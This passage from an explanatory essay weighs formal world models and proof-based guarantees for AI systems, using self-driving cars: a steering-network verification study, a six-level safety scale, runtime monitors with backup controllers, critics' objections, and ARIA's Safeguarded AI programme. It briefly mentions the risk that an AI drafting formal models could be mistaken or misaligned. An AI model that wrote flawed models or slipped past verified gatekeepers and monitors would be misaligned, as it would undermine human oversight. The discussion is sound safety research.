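| Arterial, all conditions | Refused; stayed in lane | Refused; stayed in lane | Certified; stayed in lane |

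No certified network left its lane, and the verifier's result matched the simulated drive in 10 of 12 cases. The two mismatches probably arose because the verifier allowed the strength of the fog or darkness to change between positions in the worst possible pattern, while each simulated drive kept it constant. The arterial calculation covered 133 positions, so testing ten strengths at each would require 10¹³³ combinations. The verifier took only a few minutes on one graphics processor.

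The agreement on the highway is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers chose the 1.85-second value by observing when cars left their lane there. The arterial is a fairer test because they kept the same value for it. The highway results also held for a range of other values.

The proof bounds how far a disturbance changes the steering compared with clear conditions. It does not guarantee that the car stays in its lane, because it excludes mistakes the network already makes in clear weather. It also averages over the whole road, so a long error to the left could cancel a later error to the right. In the certified low-sun case on the arterial, the car used the entire 0.67-metre margin.

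The paper's title refers to failures at intermediate strengths. For the arterial network trained only in clear conditions, low sun at full strength produced 37% of the tolerable error, but at a strength of 0.6 it produced 187%. The network would have passed a check of the full-strength image alone. Ghalan and colleagues use this to explain why the car left its lane, but the car was driving in full-strength low sun, where the calculated error was within the limit. Something else must have contributed, perhaps the unfamiliar camera views as the car drifted. The researchers call their evidence for failures between test cases preliminary and plan to test the intermediate strengths in closed loop.

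They also tried, and abandoned, a standard formula for fog. It reproduced CARLA's foggy images fairly well, but the driving network reacted much more strongly to the formula's images than to CARLA's. Images from a learned simulator can likewise look right and still be a poor test, because the driving network may respond to differences that barely affect a measure of realism.

The method has not been used in a real car. Alpamayo 1.5 has about 10 billion parameters, takes several camera views and plans speed as well as steering. The experiment does not show that the same calculation would give useful limits for a network of that size.

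### The six-level scale

Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to world models by how much safety they would provide if they worked. The driving examples in this table are illustrations.

| Level | World model | Driving example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data | A planner trained only to imitate people |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | OmniDreams or the Waymo World Model |
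| 2 | A learned generator of cause-and-effect models, checked against human-made ones | An AI system that writes Scenic programs |
| 3 | Cause-and-effect models that experts have fully audited | The same programs after a full expert audit |
| 4 | Models formally proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | A braking model derived by proof from the physics of tyres |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | A fixed limit on the steering command the software can send |

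Level 5 means that the proof needs no model of the world, not that the model is perfect. This is possible only for simple properties. A proof can guarantee that software never commands more than 10 degrees of steering, but whether 10 degrees is safe depends on the road.

Dalrymple and colleagues place hand-made models, including those for self-driving cars, at Level 4 or 5. This seems too high for the traffic models used in reachability analysis. The equations that connect acceleration, speed and distance come from physics, but the assumption that a driver will obey the speed limit does not. Level 3 is a better fit, since experts can inspect every assumption even though nobody has derived them all from physical laws. The limits on braking and response time in RSS belong at Level 3 for the same reason. A system can also use a higher-level model for its own machinery than for people.

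People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that any model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and easy to interpret. They suggest specifying a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the verifier to check all of them. Reachability analysis already does this for drivers. The model stays simple because it does not predict which behaviour the driver will choose, but this also makes the car more cautious, as in the junction example.

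### A rulebook and a set of scenarios

Dalrymple and colleagues also outline how a guaranteed safe self-driving car might work. Its specification is a "rulebook", a set of rules ranked by priority. For example, if avoiding a pedestrian ranks above staying in the lane, and staying in the lane ranks above comfort, the car may cross a lane marking to avoid a child but not to give its passengers a smoother ride. Some rules may have no ranking relative to each other. The rules can take different mathematical forms, including limits on the probability of an event and requirements on the order of events.

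The world model is a set of scenarios in which the car is supposed to operate. Each scenario contains formal models of the car's other components, nearby road users and objects, surroundings such as the road layout, weather and time of day, and people's preferences and objectives. Most of these models are expected to include probabilities, and Scenic is one suggested way to write them.

No finite set of scenarios covers everything a car might meet, so monitors check whether the assumptions in its world model still hold as it drives. If those assumptions are about to fail, a backup system takes over and follows a smaller set of essential rules, which rest on weaker assumptions about the surroundings. On a motorway, for instance, the full rulebook might govern overtaking and comfort, while the backup would only have to slow down and stop without hitting anything.

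The example is a hypothetical design, though engineers have built versions of several parts. Scenic can describe scenarios, reachability analysis can check paths against a set of behaviours, and runtime monitors can trigger a fallback. The least developed part is the formal model of the car's own learned components. Ghalan and colleagues' calculation covers one such component, a small steering network, under three kinds of disturbance on two simulated roads.

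## Whether the end-to-end turn counts against formal world models

Learned planners now drive Waymo's robotaxis and, under driver supervision, millions of Teslas. No developer sells a car with the kind of guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues outline. Critics of formal methods take this contrast as a sign of what will happen wherever people try to prove that an AI system is safe.

### The objection in five steps

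George Hotz, who founded comma.ai, made the part of the argument about driving in a March 2024 essay on his blog, geohot. Hotz wanted a machine that drives the way people do. People are not born knowing about traffic cones, so he concluded that "there shouldn't be any reference to traffic cones in your codebase". He called it ridiculous for a self-driving company to have a "cone guy", an engineer who handles cones, when people, the only drivers known to work, learn about cones from data. He credited Sutton with the best-known statement of the idea.

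Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy also appealed to the bitter lesson, and Stratechery's *Elon Dreams and Bitter Lessons* (2024) applied it to the rivalry between Tesla and Waymo. It accepted that Waymo's mix of learned and engineered parts worked better at the time, but concluded that a more fully learned system would eventually overtake it if Sutton's lesson holds for cars that can drive anywhere.

The other half comes from critics of guaranteed safe AI. In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, doubted that explicit software would outperform machine learning at the things machine learning does best. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) uses self-driving cars as a test case. The cars rely heavily on AI, lives are at risk and companies have invested millions, yet the cars ship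 without formal guarantees that they will not crash.

Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. For about two decades, well-funded developers tried to drive cars with explicit descriptions of the road, written by experts.
2. Networks that learned from data replaced those descriptions and drove better.
3. The networks won because the world is too complicated for experts to write down, which is true far beyond driving.
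4. A formal world model is also an explicit description written by experts.
5. Driving is easier to model than most of the things for which people want AI guarantees.

Formal world models will therefore probably fail too, in driving and elsewhere.

### What learning defeated

The history is roughly right, but "explicit descriptions of the road" covers things with different uses. The code that Tesla removed chose what the car should do. Planners like PDM-Closed also forecast the movements of other road users, but with no bound on the error, so nobody could have proved much from the forecasts. *Are we on the edge of a ChatGPT moment for autonomous driving*, by Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, describes Tesla's plan as a switch away from a well-engineered system with data-driven components. By that description, Tesla was giving up a way of dividing the work between components more than a theory of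 traffic.

It is also unclear whether learned systems drive better without rules. On nuPlan, the planners with the best scores combined learning and rules. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai says the company tried the same tools as its rivals and found that "pure end-to-end systems are not able to meet our safety bar". As Axios notes, Waymo has a commercial reason to say so, since a high bar protects its lead. But its cars have also driven more than 200 million miles without a driver, so its opinion deserves some weight.

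Even Hotz does not think learning is always better than explicit code. For a train, he writes, learning like a human is probably the wrong choice, because the task is "simple enough to code and test". He would have a file called train_signal.py. Explicit code does worse than learning when nobody can list the facts relevant to the task.

Stopping distance is more like the train signal than the cone, because a short formula gives it from speed, reaction time and grip, although grip is hard to measure. Judging whether a flock of geese is about to cross the road is much more like recognising cones. A safety rule can also need fewer categories than a planner. For example, the guard that Patiño Idarraga and colleagues built brakes for a solid object in its way whether or not it is a cone. RSS's rules on right of way and pedestrians do need categories, so Hotz's complaint applies more strongly to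 them.

His appeal to human drivers as a working example supports the claim that a system can learn to drive, but it doesn't show how to prove that a driver is safe, because nobody has ever proved that of a human.

### Planners compete with planners

Sutton wrote about what researchers should build into AI agents. The methods he favours find "good approximations" to a complicated world, and a planner can drive well with one. A formal world model is separate from the agent and supports a claim about what the agent does.

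Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, wrote in an online reply to Hatfield-Dodds, "There is no need to eliminate machine learning!" Under his proposal, an AI system can run any computation but must supply a proof with its answer. A simple gatekeeper checks the proof before the answer can affect the world. Guan and colleagues likewise think developers can add runtime checks without abandoning end-to-end learning.

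A learned planner is an alternative to a hand-written one because a car can follow only one path at a time. A formal world model is an alternative to other ways of showing that the path is safe, mainly testing. Testing has become more informative, but because of large fleets rather than end-to-end networks. By Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' 2017 estimate, human drivers would have six or seven fatal accidents in 200 million miles, so that many miles can reveal whether a robotaxi is much safer than a person. Confirming a rate a thousand times lower than the human one would still take 150 times as many miles.

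Testing is now a serious alternative to formal methods for supporting the claim that a car drives better than humans, but it is still weak evidence for much stronger claims. Formal methods have not provided that stronger evidence either. According to Guan and colleagues, formal verification of large end-to-end driving networks is much less developed than benchmark testing, and public evidence of safety still consists mostly of benchmark results.

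Sutton does have one argument that applies to formal models. He points out that time spent building in knowledge cannot be spent on methods that scale. An engineer who is formalising traffic behaviour, for example, is not improving the planner. This is a reason to think formal models take a lot of engineering time, but it does not show that they cannot work.

### Cautious models and accurate models

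A planner works best with the most accurate forecast, while a proof needs a model that includes everything that can happen, even if it also allows many things that won't. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) calls the second kind of model a "sound overapproximation" and makes this distinction the main reply to people who say that no model is good enough. For example, a claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true without predicting the temperature.

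In the braking example, both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second and the follower needs 60 metres to stop. Suppose that drivers in front brake at 5 metres per second squared on average in an emergency, and half of them brake harder. A forecast of 5 is then a sensible best guess, and it implies a gap of 20 metres. That gap is too short about half the time. If the driver in front brakes at 6, for example, the front car stops after 33 metres and the gap has to be 27. An upper bound of 8 is a poor prediction of how hard the next driver will brake, but the 35-metre gap it requires is long enough for every driver who stays within it.

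The success of learned models at forecasting does not show that they would be better at setting bounds. A network could halve its average forecasting error and still be useless for a proof if nobody knew its largest error.

Ammann adds that a proof need not cover a long drive. In a design called black-box simplex, a checker verifies only that the system can still recover if the AI controller runs for another couple of time steps. If it can't, a conservative backup controller takes over immediately. For a car that checks its plan ten times a second, two steps are a fifth of a second of the network's driving. This greatly reduces what has to be proved about the network. It shortens the traffic model less, because the model must also cover what other road users could do while the backup controller stops the car, which may take four seconds.

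The weak point is that soundness is easy to achieve without usefulness. A model in which any vehicle can do anything is sound, but no car could move under it. Hatfield-Dodds, replying to Ammann online, called it "risible" to claim that useful sound models are feasible. Another commenter asked how anyone would produce one for human psychology. Traffic is a milder version of that problem. Limits on braking and acceleration apply whatever a driver intends, but as in the earlier junction example, a model based on them soon treats too much of the road as blocked unless engineers assume more about the driver.

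### Where the objection has force

Hand-written rules for predicting other drivers were partial world models, and learned networks did replace them. Stratechery quotes the journalist Timothy Lee on how Waymo struggled to model interactions at junctions. Each car's movements depend on the others', so the computation grows exponentially with the number of cars. Waymo got further by training a network on the paths of real vehicles, much as developers train a language model on text. The network learned subtleties that no driving manual describes.

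This defeat does not rule out formal models, because bounding what other drivers might do is easier than forecasting what they will do. A loose traffic model is easy to write, but it makes the car timid. Tightening it takes more of the kind of knowledge about drivers that experts failed to write down, which raises the same difficulty that Waymo's engineers had.

Elluswamy gives an example that either kind of model would handle badly. In a post that wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025) reproduces in translation, he describes a drive in light rain during which Tesla's network braked well before a collision looked likely. By his account, it had to recognise that the car ahead might skid, hit the barrier and bounce back into its path. This is one video that Tesla chose, and it doesn't show what the network recognised. But a model of lawful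 driving leaves out the rebound, and a model that allowed every car to rebound at any moment would require enormous gaps between cars.

Perception causes a deeper problem. Dickson argues that a guarantee needs detailed data about the starting conditions, and that collecting it is often the most expensive part of building a model. Ammann replies that a model that allows for uncertainty can do without complete data. For example, if the car in front is between 28 and 32 metres away, the checker can assume 28. This works when a measurement is slightly off, but not when the cameras miss a pedestrian completely. To cover that case, the model would have to allow for an undetected person on every patch of road, and the car could not set off. Developers can instead estimate from tests how often perception misses people, but then the guarantee is only as reliable as those tests.

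Dickson compares this to spaceflight. Engineers used a formal tool to verify the onboard software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. About half of Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the failure risk to software. If verification had removed all of that risk, the failure rate would have fallen from about 50% to 40%. A verified gatekeeper in a car has a similarly limited effect, since it removes planning errors but doesn't prevent the car from failing to detect a pedestrian.

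Hatfield-Dodds argues more generally that a proof relative to a world model doesn't solve the problem, because "you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the model matches reality, and he would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. This seems right for perception. For stopping distances, though, moving the problem is useful, because testing on a track whether cars ever brake harder than 8 m/s² is easier than working out from a network's billions of parameters whether it will ever follow too closely.

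Hatfield-Dodds's objection to monitors is weaker. Ammann proposes monitoring the system as it runs for signs that the model is wrong, and Hatfield-Dodds replies that this would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. But the guarantee holds only relative to the model, so it makes sense to check the model.

### Whether driving is the easy case

Dickson calls autonomous vehicles a relatively simple case compared with threats such as engineered viruses or misinformation. By this reasoning, if guarantees are out of reach for cars, they must be even further out of reach for those threats.

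Ammann ranks the problems differently. Guaranteed safe AI suits fields with solid science and little chaos, such as electrical grids and supply chains. It is less suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, unless something like the law of large numbers evens out their behaviour. If a million households each use 1 kilowatt on average, and each household's use varies independently by about 1 kilowatt, their total varies by only about 1,000 kilowatts, or 0.1%. A car facing a single driver at a junction doesn't benefit from this averaging.

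By that standard, city traffic is one of the harder physical systems to model, and failure there would be little evidence about whether power grids can be modelled. But Ammann's own summary of the field lists autonomous vehicles among its current or near-future uses, alongside aviation and railways. Both can be true if the guarantee is narrow, such as never following too closely on a motorway. Guaranteeing everything a robotaxi does in a city would be much harder.

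Dickson is probably right about viruses and misinformation, and Ammann does not expect guarantees for chatbots either. But we cannot generalize from driving to all formal world models, because many of the systems Ammann has in mind are easier to model than traffic.

### How far the turn should move a belief

One way to weigh evidence is to ask how likely it would be if a claim were true, and how likely if the claim were false. The ratio between the two is the likelihood ratio, and it updates a belief as follows:

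odds after = odds before × P(evidence if true) / P(evidence if false)

A belief of 50% corresponds to odds of 1 to 1. If the evidence is half as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds fall to 1 to 2, or a belief of about 33%. If the evidence is equally likely either way, the belief should not change, however striking the evidence is.

People who argue about formal world models often run together three claims. Applied to traffic, they are:

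- **Soundness:** engineers can write a model that real road users almost never violate and that still lets a car make progress.
- **Affordability:** a developer can build and maintain such a model for a whole service area at an acceptable cost.
- **Adoption:** developers will use such models even if no law requires them to.

The evidence also consists of two separate facts: learned planners have replaced hand-written ones (the end-to-end turn), and no company sells a car with a formal guarantee about its behaviour in traffic. The probabilities below are illustrative and nobody has measured them. I use them to show which judgments matter.

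| Evidence | Claim | Likelihood if true | Likelihood if false | Ratio | A 50% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned planners replaced hand-written ones | Soundness | 90% | 95% | 0.95 | 49% |
| | Affordability | 80% | 90% | 0.89 | 47% |
| | Adoption | 70% | 90% | 0.78 | 44% |
| No car has a formal guarantee | Soundness | 80% | 95% | 0.84 | 46% |
| | Affordability | 50% | 95% | 0.53 | 34% |
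| | Adoption | 25% | 95% | 0.26 | 21% |

The end-to-end turn is barely evidence against the soundness of formal world models, because a developer with a perfect traffic model would still need a planner to choose the path, and would want the best one available. To get a ratio of 0.5, a critic would have to believe that sound models would have given hand-written planners a better than even chance of surviving, and it is hard to see why they would have. The turn is somewhat stronger evidence against adoption, because companies that badly wanted formal guarantees might have avoided networks without an object list, since the list supplies the distances that a safety rule needs.

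Dickson relies on much stronger evidence, the lack of cars with formal guarantees. He argues that proofs about physical systems would be worth so much money that, if they were remotely practical, we could easily name several. This is a good economic argument, but it applied just as well in 2020, when planners still used hand-written rules. Those planners had no formal guarantees either, so the end-to-end turn cannot be the reason the guarantees are missing.

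Multiplying the two ratios for a claim would exaggerate the effect, because a company that doesn't care about guarantees is more likely both to drop its object list and to ship without a proof. There is also some evidence in favor of adoption, since Waymo and NVIDIA both keep a separate layer that checks the network's paths against explicit limits. If such a layer is 80% likely when developers are willing to adopt formal models and 50% likely when they are not, the ratio is 1.6, and the probability of adoption rises from 21% to 30%. The increase is modest because a rule-based check falls well short of a proof.

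Different numbers will give different answers, but only unusual ones would make the turn to end-to-end driving strong evidence against the soundness of formal world models. Fairly ordinary numbers are enough to make the record evidence against their voluntary adoption.

### If AI writes the models

The objection also assumes that experts write formal world models by hand, which may not stay true for long. Ammann reads Sutton's bitter lesson as an argument against hard-coded heuristics and in favour of whatever scales well with computation, such as learning and search. An AI system that drafts a formal model and searches for proofs uses both, so on this reading the lesson could favour formal methods.

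Ammann now directs a programme on this at ARIA, a British government research funder. In the programme's May 2026 thesis (*Safeguarded AI*), Ammann says that the effort of proving things has historically scaled poorly with system size, and that AI tools could change this. As a precedent for the proofs themselves, formally verified software components in an earlier US military programme held up under sustained attack by security testers, including on a manned helicopter. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists £22 million for eight projects that test whether AI can help prove the security of production software and hardware.

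Much of the thesis rests on the fact that some proofs are hard to find and easy to check. AI can do the search, and a small trusted program can do the checking. A car-following rule shows what the result might look like. Take the quantity

h = gap + v_f²/(2·b_max) − v_r²/(2·b_min)

The symbols come from the RSS formula, and h is the distance that would be left if the front car braked at b_max and the rear car at b_min until both stopped. While the rear car brakes at b_min or harder, h cannot shrink, because the front car's stopping distance falls by no more than the distance that car travels, and the rear car's falls by at least the distance it travels. If b_min is smaller than b_max and h starts above zero, the cars never touch. Finding h takes some insight, but a few lines of algebra are enough to check it.

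The same algebra works for any value of b_max. The earlier braking example fails if b_max is 8 and passes if it is 5, and a proof checker would accept both calculations. It can't check whether a car with good tyres can brake at 8, because the proof doesn't cover how hard real cars can brake. If an AI system wrote the model and chose 5 because few recorded drivers had braked harder, the car could still crash even though the proof was correct.

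Ammann's thesis acknowledges that as AI takes over the proofs, trust concentrates in the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit carefully. In an earlier reply, Ammann warned against fully automating the modelling, in case the AI system made mistakes or was misaligned, and proposed narrow AI assistants that suggest edits and look for counterexamples while people stay able to read the whole model.

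For traffic, an assistant like that could search a fleet's recordings for any car that braked harder than the model's limit. One such car would refute the limit. If the search found none in a million emergency stops, we could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about three stops in a million exceed it. The test would need repeating whenever tyres, brakes or the mix of vehicles changed. AI can make such searches much less work, but they still wouldn't prove that the limit always holds.

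Dickson predicted in 2024 that AI would help with proving far more than with modelling, and that major help for serious threats would need superintelligence, which would come too late. The prediction looks too pessimistic about writing models, since a formal model is a kind of program and AI systems now write programs very well. It holds up better for the part of modelling that involves finding out how the world behaves. An AI system can quickly draft many traffic models, but someone still has to compare them with real roads.

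In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said the programme would no longer concentrate on control of physical systems and would also cover software and hardware verification, partly because feedback comes much faster in information technology. The 2026 thesis puts cybersecurity first and lists transport among the areas for later. It also says that timely international agreement to put powerful AI behind verified gatekeepers has become less likely. These statements from the approach's own supporters are further evidence against its quick adoption, though not against its soundness.

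Hatfield-Dodds has called guaranteed safe AI "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration project, saying he would love to see one and perhaps lose his bet. A defender replied that the paper was less than a year old. ARIA's programme runs until the end of 2027, and a verified firewall was Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration. If the firewall works, it will show that AI can make proofs about software practical, but not whether anyone can write a traffic model that is both sound and tight enough for driving.
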